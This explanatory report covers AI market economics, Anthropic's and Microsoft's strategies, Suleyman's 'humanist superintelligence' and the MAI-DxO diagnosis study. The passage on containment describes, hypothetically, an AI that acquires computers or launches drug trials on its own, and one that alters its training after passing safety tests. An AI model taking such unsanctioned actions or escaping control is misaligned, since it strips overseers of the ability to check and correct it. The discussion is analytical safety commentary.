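Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time, while the company's commitments to its suppliers are fixed. Leaving still takes work because, as Sofi explains, models respond differently to the same instructions and use different formats. A customer may therefore have to retest its software and rebuild parts of it.

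Vercel, a developer platform that sends customers' requests to many different models, has the clearest figures on switching. Open models, which any cloud company can supply, handled 13 per cent of its text in April 2026 and more than half in August, TechCentral.ie reports.

Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of spending on the platform, although it must have handled less than half of the text. Its customers therefore paid nearly twice as much per unit of text as everyone else on average, and probably more. This fits Nadella's account of routing for routine work, but it also shows how much buyers will pay for work they don't send to a cheap model.

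Vercel's customers aren't a typical sample because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy, while a large bank may take a year to approve a second model. A few heavy users with simple tasks could also have moved a lot of text between models even if few customers switched.

Anthropic's customers are staying and spending far more. For every $100 a group of customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after accounting for those who left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900.

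That growth does not show that customers are loyal to a single supplier, because a customer could spend nine times as much with Anthropic and also start buying from OpenAI. About a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from five customers, and customers of that size have the most to gain from training their own model, as Cursor did.

Sales can also shift quickly between the leaders. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, compared with Anthropic's $4.59 billion, but Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion. A customer who chose OpenAI in 2025 because it looked likely to win would have had reason to reconsider within months. Spending is divided among companies, and buyers don't choose on price alone.

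### How much do model companies keep?

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Nadella, Dylan Patel said that Anthropic's gross margin had passed 60 per cent in 2025. He gave no source, and there were no public accounts to check. The S-1 now supports the direction of his claim, and the margin has kept rising since.

Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 85 cents a year later. The last two rows below are calculated from Anthropic's totals for computing and operating losses.

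| Left from each dollar of Anthropic's revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| After serving customers | $0.12 | $0.85 |
| After serving, partner fees and marketing | $0.02 | $0.66 |
| After all computing, including research | −$1.01 | $0.45 |
| After all operating costs | −$1.84 | −$0.04 |

The 85 cents depends on how Anthropic splits the cost of the machines it uses both to serve customers and to train new models, and it doesn't disclose the split. Its cost of serving customers also excludes free use of Claude. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use cost at most $640 million in the half-year, and including that cost would lower the 85 cents to about 81. Half-year figures in a filing like this are also normally unaudited.

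Even so, the margin is very hard to explain if AI models are a commodity. A petrol station could not charge nearly seven times what it paid for its fuel, but Anthropic did roughly that in a year when open models stayed a few months behind and OpenAI and Google sold close rivals.

Anthropic isn't rich in the ordinary sense because it spent at least two thirds of its computing budget on training, research and its own internal use, as the bottom row shows. A drug company is similar when each pill costs pennies to make but the research costs billions. The price of a drug collapses when its patent expires and other companies may copy it. Something comparable to an AI model appears much sooner than a patent expires, so the model's maker has to keep paying to develop the next one.

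Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's losses deepened, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. OpenAI's accounts are not public, but its figures for 2025 reached the press through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion that year, nearly half of which it paid to Microsoft, and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. These totals don't show what OpenAI earns on each request, so Anthropic's margin may be unusual.

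Companies often publicise a run rate, which is sales over a short period scaled up to a full year, instead of revenue. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts Anthropic's run rate at more than $65 billion in July 2026, up from $47 billion a few months before, and warns that this is a projection. Based on the filing, Anthropic's revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year in the second quarter and, after growing by 45 per cent, about $67 billion in the third. The July figure was therefore realistic, but if sales had already reached that rate in July, they can't have grown much in August and September.

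Slower growth would be dangerous for Anthropic because of how much it has promised to pay for computing. Tom's Hardware puts the total for its named computing contracts at $782 billion to $807 billion over the coming decade, including at least $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, and most of the contracts are hard to cancel.

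Anthropic also warns that its margins may fall when new machines arrive before the revenue to pay for them. It has been short of computing power, so it has not had to cut prices to fill idle machines. A glut would test its pricing power much more than 2026 has. According to TechCentral.ie, the filing also warns that advanced models may become less distinct from each other.

### A market with two or three winners

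Profit margins on AI models are too high for the models to be a commodity, and the leading company has changed too often to support the view that one company will win. A few companies could instead share most of the profit while competing hard for it.

John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, explained in the early 1990s how such markets arise. In some industries a company can win customers by spending more on research or advertising, and that spending costs the same however many customers it has. When the market grows, a better product brings in more revenue, so the leading companies spend more on improving theirs. A newcomer then has to match a larger budget, so the market can become ten times bigger and still have room for only a few leaders.

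Anthropic's accounts fit this description. In a year, its revenue rose about fourteenfold and its research and development spending about fivefold. In six months, it used at least $5.9 billion of computing for research, training and internal use. That spending doesn't buy a lasting lead, but almost no start-up could afford it.

A large number of models on sale doesn't mean there will be many winners. Microsoft's Foundry catalogue has more than 11,000 models, according to Sofi, but most of the spending could still go to a few of them. Nadella was right that customers would have plenty of choice, but for the hardest work they have perhaps three serious suppliers.

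All of this evidence comes from models whose makers have had to keep regaining their lead. Anthropic hopes to change that, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its core plan as recursive self-improvement. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If one company succeeded well before the others, its models should stay at the top of the index for much longer than seven weeks, and open models should fall further behind. Prices and margins might take longer to change, because customers would still have contracts and software built around the older models.

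## Why did Nadella begin to warn in 2026 that a few models could take everything?

In 2025 Nadella thought that the companies behind the best AI models might do brilliant work without profiting from it. By June 2026 he feared that they would take the profit out of every other industry. In an essay posted on X on 14 June, he warned of "a few models that eat everything they see". The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* contrasts this with his claim, fifteen months earlier, that models were becoming commodities. In the meantime Microsoft had lost ground to Anthropic in coding tools, and Anthropic's margins had kept rising. Nadella had also begun to think of models as machines that learn from the people who use them, and he had already told Patel that such a model could be the single winner.

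### Human capital and token capital

Nadella wants firms to build two kinds of capital. Human capital is the knowledge, judgement and relationships of their employees. Token capital is AI capability that a firm builds and owns. The name comes from the tokens that models process, but buying tokens doesn't create token capital. In the Stratechery interview, Nadella said that it includes the firm's own trained weights and is "not a bunch of API calls", meaning requests to somebody else's model. A law firm could spend $1 million a year on Claude and own no token capital, but it would gain some if it recorded how its lawyers correct Claude's drafts and trained a model on those corrections.

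According to The Indian Express (2026), Nadella expects human capital to become more valuable as AI spreads, because people set the goals and notice connections between fields. He writes that without their direction, "you have compute running in circles."

Nadella worries about firms that use AI without keeping what they learn from it. An insurer's underwriters, for example, may know from experience which ports lose the most cargo. When they correct the quotes that an AI system drafts, each correction contains a little of that knowledge. If the corrections help train a model that other insurers also rent, those insurers soon quote just as well, and the first insurer has paid for the model while helping its competitors.

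Model companies generally promise business customers not to train on their data, which makes this route less likely. But a model company could instead pay experienced underwriters to teach its model, or start selling insurance itself.

Nadella compares the danger to the first wave of globalisation. Outsourcing hollowed out industrial regions while national GDP looked healthy, and people there still live with the consequences. This is an odd example for someone who wanted to judge AI by economic growth, because in this case growth hid the damage. He wants "a frontier ecosystem, not just a frontier model", in which companies in every industry and country own some of the AI they depend on.

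### Teaching a model about butter

Nadella proposes building token capital through a "learning loop", which he also calls a "hill-climbing machine" because it improves in small steps towards a goal. Land O'Lakes, an American farm cooperative, has tried part of this approach with butter.

Microsoft (2025) had already announced a multiyear alliance with Land O'Lakes to build tools such as "Oz", an assistant that uses the cooperative's agricultural data to advise farmers. In 2026 Land O'Lakes began testing MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, on tasks in its butter formulation process. Josh Bersin's *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that the cooperative customised a copy of the model with thousands of internal documents, Teams messages and Outlook emails. Bersin is not a neutral observer, because his company is also a customer of Microsoft's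 tuning service.

Nadella's full loop has three parts. The details below are invented, but they show how a butter maker might build each one.

- **Private evaluations.** The company collects 100 past requests for new recipes, along with the answers its specialists approved, and scores every model on them. Nadella told Thompson that tests like these may be the most important intellectual property a firm creates, and that new failures should keep changing them.
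- **A private training environment.** The model practises by reinforcement learning in a safe copy of the company's systems. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* calls these environments "training gyms for AI".
- **A searchable knowledge base.** The model can look up an old trial with a particular fat content instead of having to memorise it, which also saves tokens.

The loop closes when specialists use the model and correct it, because their corrections become new tests and new training material.

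For Nadella, a firm controls its AI if it can replace the base model without losing what the firm has learned. Suppose a general model passes 60 of the butter maker's 100 tests, and training raises this to 85. A newer general model then passes 75 with no special training. Any competitor can rent the new model and get 75, but the butter maker can train it in its own environment and might reach 92. The butter maker has to discard the weights of its old tuned model, but it keeps the tests, records and training environment that let it train a better one.

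The same example shows how the advantage could disappear. If the next general model passes 97 tests without training, the loop will have almost nothing left to add. Nadella claims that firms that start early will keep their lead when the next big model arrives, but that depends on the work. A general model can learn chemistry from textbooks, but it can't learn why one customer rejected a batch in 2019 unless somebody gives it the records.

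Microsoft has sold the loop as a service, Frontier Tuning, since 2 June 2026, twelve days before the essay. It had offered fine-tuning before, but Nadella admitted to Thompson that this "kind of didn't work" because Microsoft lacked the tools and a way to collect the data. The new version looks more promising on Microsoft's own numbers. In Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), an executive reports that tuning raised successful task completion in the company's human resources department from 13 to 87 per cent. But Microsoft gives no result for an ordinary model with access to the same documents, so some of the gain may have come from the documents rather than the training.

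The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* reports that a tuned Microsoft model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on some Excel requests at a tenth of the cost. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1 was only about level with DeepSeek V3.2, an older open-weight model, before tuning. If Microsoft's figures are right, training a middling model on a narrow job can make it as good at that job as a leading one.

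Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, agrees with Nadella that firms should rely on their own tests rather than public leaderboards, but he doesn't see how a learning loop gives an organisation an advantage. His doubt is reasonable, because if every butter maker buys the same service from Microsoft, a loop becomes a cost of staying in business. A firm would still gain if its records were better than its competitors'.

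### Who owns what the employees know?

Nadella's essay is about firms losing their knowledge to model companies, but employees could lose theirs to the firm in a similar way. At Land O'Lakes, for example, emails and messages contained what particular people had learned about making butter. Once a model has absorbed that knowledge, the company can keep using it after those people leave. They may therefore lose bargaining power even as their judgement becomes more valuable to the company.

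Microsoft's treatment of its staff is an early test of the claim that human capital gains value. In October 2026 it offered voluntary departure packages to about 60,000 employees. Asked about this at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Nadella denied that the aim was simply to replace people with algorithms, according to KultureGeek's *Microsoft*. He said Microsoft wanted people to feel they were making their own decisions. He also described the team behind Copilot Cowork, whose eleven developers no longer build the product directly but build a "software factory" that produces it.

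Ekonomist's *Microsoft'ta 60 bin çalışana gönüllü ayrılık teklifi* adds that he expects software engineering to keep growing and everyone to become a kind of manager. The departures on offer are voluntary, and each of those eleven developers may now be worth more than before. But a company can need fewer people even as its human capital becomes more valuable per person, and Nadella's essay offers little comfort to those it no longer needs.

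He was more open about this in the Wall Street Journal interview that followed the essay, which the Hindustan Times reprinted. He criticised executives who treat AI mainly as a way to cut jobs and said they should reorganise the work instead, though he conceded this would involve "a lot of displacement". He also criticised the leading AI companies' public messaging, saying they can't announce that white-collar jobs are finished and that AI might be a weapon, and then ask for all the electricity to build data centres. He thought better messaging alone would not earn the industry "social permission" to continue.

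### "AGI-pilled" about the economy

Nadella made his starkest statement of the argument on 17 November, at the roundtable after his Ignite keynote. After one reporter asked about Anthropic's new office products, Nilay Patel of The Verge asked Nadella how he was thinking about AI more generally. According to The Verge's report, which Slashdot quotes at length, Nadella said he was "AGI-pilled" about how AGI could change the way the economy is organised. He thought it was strange and narrow to see AI as a contest between technology firms over the next trillion dollars of market value.

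His main question was, "If intelligence has network effects, what is the future of a firm?" A product has network effects if each new user makes it more useful to the others. A model would have them if it learned from every customer. One hospital's corrections would improve the model's advice to other hospitals, better advice would attract more hospitals, and their corrections would improve it again. The same model could improve this way in banking and law. A firm that hired people for their expertise would then have little to offer that its customers couldn't get directly from the model.

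If that led to a single firm, Nadella said, "then it's over, right? For all of us." He told the journalists that they too would end up as "some affiliate of Anthropic".

He also argued that nobody in a democracy could win an election if an economy had "only capital and there's no labor". This step is weaker, because people without jobs could still vote to tax the owner of the model and share out the money. Nadella had told Thompson in June that he had an issue with universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, because he wants people to have agency and dignity in their work. That is a respectable view about how people should live, but it doesn't show that an economy without much labour would be unworkable. It does help explain why the survival of ordinary firms matters so much to him.

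### Did he change his mind?

At Davos in January 2026, Nadella predicted that "there are going to be multiple models" and said "it's a multi model world", as Digiday's *‘A multi-model world’* reports. By November he was demanding many models rather than predicting them, saying that if the economy needs more than one or two firms, there must by definition be as many models as firms, according to Infobae.

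The January forecast is easy to confuse with the November demand, but only the forecast would be wrong if one model took 95 per cent of the market. Nadella could still make the demand, and could say that meeting it had become more urgent. The demand is weak evidence of what he expects to happen, because an economy can need something and not get it.

The demand doesn't follow "by definition" either. Millions of firms use Excel and remain separate firms. Sharing a model threatens them only if the model takes over the knowledge that makes them different. Nadella's conclusion therefore depends on intelligence having network effects, which he introduced with an "if".

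He has also changed what he means by many models. In 2025 he was mostly predicting competition between suppliers. In 2026 he often means a tuned model for each firm, but ten thousand companies could each tune MAI-Thinking-1 and Microsoft would be the only supplier. In June, Thompson suggested to him that the deep customisation he was describing was possible only with Microsoft's MAI models, and Nadella replied "That's correct". Later in the interview he added that firms could also tune an open-weight model elsewhere and bring it into Copilot, though that would probably be less convenient.

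The essay makes a new forecast about politics. Nadella writes that if only a few models take all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". His own comparison with globalisation counts against this. Voters in industrial regions objected to outsourcing, but much of the political reaction came after the factories had closed, and it didn't bring most of them back. Lockwood bluntly rejects the hope that value will spread widely. "This is not how capitalism works," he writes, and he thinks Nadella knows it.

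The Decoder suggests that Nadella's warning makes most sense if models are becoming commodities more slowly than he had hoped. This fits well with the evidence that open models have stayed a few months behind and that customers have paid Anthropic far more for its newest models than they cost to run. The roundtable also began with a question about Anthropic selling office software, which is much closer to Microsoft's main business than coding tools are. In 2025 Nadella warned model companies that someone could copy their work, and a year later he gave their customers the same warning about the customers' own work, which suggests that he now thinks the model companies are in the stronger position.

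Nadella has not abandoned his earlier theory, though. In November 2025 he doubted that one model would learn from everyone and end the competition, but in 2026 he talked as if it might. He seems to have raised his estimate of a danger he had already recognised, but it is unclear by how much, because he has never given a probability.

His views on safety changed more clearly. In February 2025 he had expected the courts to stop a runaway AI. According to Constantin's *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (2026), he said at DealBook that if alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) failed, "we are in a world of hurt", and he called for a ban on models with unreadable reasoning. People can check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble only if they can read it. Unlike liability, a ban would apply before a model did any harm. He had already moved this way in September, when he welcomed "deliberate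 pacing" and the idea of placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to Business Today's *‘If it’s not under human control, it’s not worth pursuing’*.

### Why cheap models suit Microsoft

A company can gain by encouraging competition in a complement, which is a product that customers use alongside its own, as they use ink with a printer. Joel Spolsky, a software writer who once worked on Excel, popularised this idea in 2002 as "commoditize your complement".

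In an invented example, a firm will pay up to $100 a month for an AI assistant, which needs a model and a cloud to run it. The model costs its owner $10 and the cloud service costs its provider $20. If only one model is good enough, its owner might charge $60. The cloud company can then charge at most $40, for a profit of $20. If several equally good models compete, the price of the model falls towards $10. The cloud company can then charge up to $90, for a profit of $70, or keep its price at $40, which lowers the total to $50 and attracts customers who would not pay $100.

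The cloud company keeps the gain only if customers can't easily switch to another cloud. If cloud companies compete as hard as model makers do, the price of the whole assistant falls towards $30 and customers get the gain instead.

Sofi compares Nadella's advice to Microsoft's licensing of MS-DOS, with AI models in place of the computers. When IBM launched its PC in 1981, Microsoft supplied the operating system but kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. Compaq and others then built machines that ran the same programs, so most buyers no longer needed an IBM.

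The comparison is good but incomplete, because Microsoft dominated PC operating systems but has only about a fifth of the cloud market, less than Amazon. Cheap models would help Amazon's cloud too. Microsoft also owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the company's reorganisation in October 2025, a stake then worth about $135 billion. If cheap models halved OpenAI's value, Microsoft would lose over $67 billion on paper. When Thompson asked Nadella how his roles as investor and operator fit together, he replied that Microsoft is an operating company and that "investment is just more of an accident". Azure's sales are far larger than Copilot's, which are $2 billion to $4 billion a year according to an estimate Sofi cites.

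### Putting rival models in the same product

Microsoft's products increasingly follow the strategy. Nadella promised Thompson that each would offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as any that customers bring. The products share one harness, so Microsoft can replace the model underneath. Nadella uses the "auto" setting most of the time, and he called training models to route requests one of Microsoft's biggest pieces of continuous learning. Microsoft therefore learns from many customers which model is good enough for each task, and that knowledge becomes more useful as the number of models grows.

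In early June, Copilot Cowork's documentation still named only Anthropic's models, but the product seems to have added others soon after. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal described it as letting users choose among several models, including cheaper ones.

Microsoft takes the same approach for developers with Foundry, which offers its own models alongside its rivals'. Sofi notes that the tools, billing and deployment remain on Azure whichever model a customer picks.

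In June, Microsoft was still considering its most aggressive step, which was to host a version of DeepSeek for Copilot. Developers could already use DeepSeek's very cheap models through Foundry, but Copilot would make them available to ordinary office workers. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse DeepSeek of distilling their models, which means training its own models on their answers. The Wall Street Journal expected that hosting DeepSeek could take business from OpenAI and Anthropic, which already faced the prospect of a long price war. Microsoft has invested in one of them and has a multibillion-dollar agreement with the other.

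Nadella is relaxed about distillation in general. At Davos he advised firms to build their own models by distilling several others. He told Thompson that Microsoft avoids distillation while developing the MAI models, to keep their origins clean. But at the very end, he said, it uses a form of distillation with OpenAI technology it has licensed. Microsoft can therefore use a leading supplier's models to improve the ones it hopes will replace them.

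### Does the dependence move to the cloud?

A firm that follows Nadella's advice depends less on any one model company, but it may depend more on the company that runs its learning loop. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026) raises the question of whether Microsoft's answer avoids concentration or just moves it. It lists the cloud, office software, developer tools and the system that checks employees' identities as places where one company could gain control. The butter maker, for example, would probably find it harder to change its cloud than its model.

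| Part of the loop | New model, same cloud | New cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and past answers | Keeps them | Can take them, if the format is open |
| Tuned model | Has to train a new one | Needs the right to run it elsewhere |
| Training environment | Keeps it | May have to rebuild it |
| Knowledge base | Keeps it | Has to move it and reconnect its tools |
| Rules on who may see what | Keeps them | Has to set them up again |

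Microsoft presents some of these connections as benefits. In Frontier Tuning, for instance, a tuned model inherits the customer's existing access rules, so employees can't use it to get at documents they aren't allowed to read. This protection is valuable, but the customer would also have to replace it if it left Microsoft.

Nadella doesn't deal with this problem in his essay, and Sofi uses the essay's comparison with globalisation against him. Sofi cites a World Intellectual Property Organization study that found Chinese labour received about 1 per cent of the price of an iPhone 7, while Apple received 42 per cent. The factory was essential, but Apple controlled the design, the software and the relationship with the customer. If models become interchangeable, their makers will be in the factory's position, while the cloud will be more like a port that everyone's goods have to pass through.

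Regulators are looking at how hard it is for customers to leave a cloud provider. In Britain, the CMA's cloud inquiry recommended that the regulator consider investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon have "strategic market status". For now, the CMA is relying on steps the two companies agreed to take on data-transfer fees and compatibility. It has also opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software, which could examine licensing terms that make the software more expensive or less attractive to run on Amazon's or Google's cloud. The European Union's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and from January 2027 it bars them from charging customers to take their data out.

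American courts found around 2000 that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in PC operating systems, the business it had built while computers were becoming commodities. That is a good reason for regulators not to rely on the company's assurances. It doesn't mean that Azure will become a monopoly too, which would be much harder with three large clouds in the market.

### Microsoft's reply

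A Microsoft spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that Nadella's campaign was not a "zero-sum game" and that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic would continue. Nadella argues more broadly that platforms do well when other companies create more value on them than the platform keeps. Adobe and Autodesk, for example, built large businesses on Windows.

On dependence, Microsoft (2026) describes Foundry as open and modular and promises that customers can swap "the model, the trainer, the tools" without rebuilding the rest. The promise would be stronger if it also covered the cloud. Microsoft has also joined OpenEnv, a community that works on open training environments, which could make the hardest part of the loop easier to move. It tells customers that they own a tuned model and the knowledge in it, but ownership is worth much less if they can use the model only on Azure.

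Microsoft could fairly argue that a powerful cloud company is less dangerous than a powerful model company. A cloud company can raise its prices, but it doesn't learn its customers' business, whereas a model company could use what its model learned from all its customers to compete with them. But Microsoft is also building models, agents and office software, and Asianet Newsable reports that it aims to supply nearly every layer of business AI. The argument works only if Microsoft's own products never learn from the data it stores for customers.

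Nadella's commercial interest in cheap models is a reason to discount claims that rest on his word alone, such as how well Frontier Tuning works or how close a monopoly is. It also helps explain why he warns about models but not the cloud. But it can't by itself explain why his position changed between 2025 and 2026, because Azure stood to gain from cheap models in both years. What had changed was the strength of Microsoft's competitors.

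His motive doesn't make the advice bad, either. Sofi, who makes the most detailed case against it, still thinks firms should follow it by keeping their data and tests in portable formats and regularly trying other models. Sofi thinks they should also make it easier to switch cloud providers, by limiting their use of services that run on only one provider and keeping a second provider in use where practical. Microsoft would gain if firms could switch models easily, but it could lose business if they could switch clouds easily. Nadella would give much better evidence of his sincerity by pressing for easy exits from Azure as hard as he presses for interchangeable models than by warning about Anthropic again.

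## What is humanist superintelligence, and could it be kept within limits?

Nadella's warnings in 2026 are mostly about who will own the best AI. When Suleyman announced his superintelligence team in 2025, he asked what kind of AI people want. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines humanist superintelligence (HSI) as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". Suleyman expects each system to work on particular problems, usually within one field, and to have real restrictions on its autonomy.

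Suleyman rejects "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". For example, a medical humanist superintelligence might diagnose patients better than any doctor but have no power to start a drug trial or rent more computers for itself, while an unbounded system could decide to do both. He also wants developers to put avoiding harm ahead of accelerating.

Suleyman writes at one point in the essay that HSI will deliver the benefits of science without the "uncontrollable risks", but near the end he only hopes to avoid "some of the risks". The weaker claim is easier to defend, because he also writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert has given him a reassuring answer about how to guarantee safety.

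### Containment and alignment

Suleyman distinguishes two ways of keeping AI safe: containment, which means securing and controlling a system, and alignment, which means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. A bank uses similar methods with its cashiers. It tries to hire honest people, which is like alignment, but it also has a locked vault, cameras and a limit on what one cashier can pay out. It uses both methods because it can't be sure who is honest, and locks sometimes fail.

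Containment was already the central idea of *The Coming Wave*, the book Suleyman published with Michael Bhaskar in 2023. There it meant society's ability to limit or shut down whole technologies, including synthetic biology, at any stage. The book says containment has rarely worked, since useful technologies have nearly always spread and nuclear weapons are only a partial exception. It still argues that containment has to be possible, through layers of measures, from technical safety work and audits to control of the chip supply and international treaties.

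In the essay, the word mostly refers to controlling a particular AI system. Suleyman returns to the older meaning when he writes that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, all the time.

He wants this effort to be permanent because a superintelligence could keep improving itself. If an AI passes a safety test in January and has changed its own training by March, the January result may no longer apply.

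A small annual risk becomes large over many years. Suppose developers have a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control of a system. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. With ten such systems and independent risks, it is over 99 per cent. Suleyman's answer is that domain-specific systems pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges", so his proposal depends heavily on whether systems can be kept domain-specific.

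### Companions, medicine and clean energy

Suleyman gives three examples of what HSI would do. The first is a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one. It would take on some of the mental load of daily life, work alongside teachers to help students, and challenge its user's mistakes. He wants it to support human relationships without replacing them.

He expects that within a few years AI will diagnose at an expert level across all of medicine and improve planning in hospitals. He also predicts cheap and abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, with AI helping to find battery materials, run electricity grids and make fusion work. He acknowledges that data centres are one reason the world will need so much more electricity.

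The energy work could fit his definition quite well. A system might propose new battery materials and leave chemists to make and test them. A companion is close to the opposite of a domain-specific system, because its user may ask about anything from a tax form to a failing marriage. To get things done, it would also need access to the user's messages and accounts. Medicine falls between the two, and it is the only one of the three for which Suleyman offers experimental results.

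### How MAI-DxO diagnoses a patient

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which Suleyman co-authored, describes the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) and the test the team built for it. The test uses 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025.

In this test, a doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils have not improved with antibiotics. Most earlier tests gave an AI the whole case at once. Here, the doctor or AI can then ask a question, order a test, or end the case by committing to a diagnosis.

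A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model marks the final answer, which counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, and tests cost what a large American health system charges.

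MAI-DxO is scaffolding that makes one language model play five doctors. Dr Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities. Dr Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart, while Dr Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr Stewardship objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would do. Dr Checklist checks that the tests exist and the reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis.

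The choice of test matters because a sensible-looking test can be nearly useless. Suppose a patient has a 60 per cent chance of having disease A and a 40 per cent chance of having disease B. If a test comes back positive in 90 per cent of A cases and 80 per cent of B cases, a positive result raises the probability of A only to 63 per cent. If the test were positive in just 10 per cent of B cases, a positive result would raise it to 93 per cent.

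In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model considered poisons inside the hospital in the first round and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

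### Did it beat doctors?

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 American and British physicians with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians attempted the 56 newest cases, while the AI systems attempted all 304. This difference didn't give the AI an advantage, because it tended to do better on the newest cases.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of a case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
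| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Suleyman exaggerates these results in his essay. He writes that MAI-DxO reached 85 per cent, and that human doctors "max out at about 20%" and order many more expensive tests. In the paper, 20 per cent is the doctors' average, and the best of them reached 41 per cent. The version of MAI-DxO that scored 85.5 per cent spent more than twice as much as the doctors did. The version with a budget did beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost, so he could have quoted its results instead of combining those of two versions.

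The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. All were generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist, and they could not consult textbooks, search engines or colleagues. The researchers banned searching because the published answers are online.

A more important limit is that every patient in the test was seriously ill. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asks whether the system is "Finding zebras, not recognising horses". If a clinic sees 1,000 people with headaches and one has a rare brain disease, a system that finds that patient but wrongly suspects the disease in 5 per cent of the others would send about 50 people for needless scans. The test could not detect this fault because it included no healthy patients.

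### The 2026 results

Microsoft published a stronger comparison in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026, this time letting doctors use reference materials such as books and websites. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO solved 83.2 per cent of the journal cases and the doctors 36.1 per cent, and that the AI's tests cost a half to a third as much as the doctors'. Without the materials, doctors solved about 22 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*.

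The study added 325 cases from a hospital emergency department, on which MAI-DxO scored 80.3 per cent and doctors 46.8 per cent. These cases are less exotic, but they come only from patients the hospital went on to admit. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed 71 cases from the wider collection and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. If that sample is typical, about 18 per cent of the unreviewed answers are wrong, and a doctor who diagnosed those cases correctly would lose marks.

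The Gatekeeper is still a weakness because it replies clearly to every question, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or lie about the hand sanitiser. Also, no one was treated based on the AI's answers, so the study can't show whether patients would recover faster or more often.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system directly and independent physicians will assess the same cases. Researchers have already tested AMIE, Google's rival diagnostic AI, in a working clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a panel used later test results and specialists' notes to determine each patient's diagnosis, and evaluators rated treatment plans without knowing whether a doctor or AMIE had written them.

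*Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that Suleyman expects major deployments in 2027. That leaves little time for the Boston study to finish and for doctors to act on it. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) calls testing with health organisations "an essential step before any broader roll out", which is the right standard for judging next year's plans.

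Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a health model that Microsoft is building with the Mayo Clinic. The clinic will own the model and be the first to use it. Microsoft has also opened a preview of Copilot Health, which combines a subscriber's medical records with data from devices such as watches.

### Can a system be superhuman in only one field?

Some systems are clearly very capable at one task and limited to it. Chess programs can beat every human but do nothing else, and AlphaFold, from Suleyman's old company DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins but can't hold a conversation. Both work on problems that people can state precisely, with a clear measure of success.

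MAI-DxO is different because nearly all its skill comes from a general model, which could also write software or plan a holiday. On its own, o3 solved 78.6 per cent of the journal cases, and the five-doctor panel without a budget raised this to 81.9 per cent. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the saving on tests was. Nori and colleagues attribute the result to frontier models' combination of a generalist's range with a specialist's depth.

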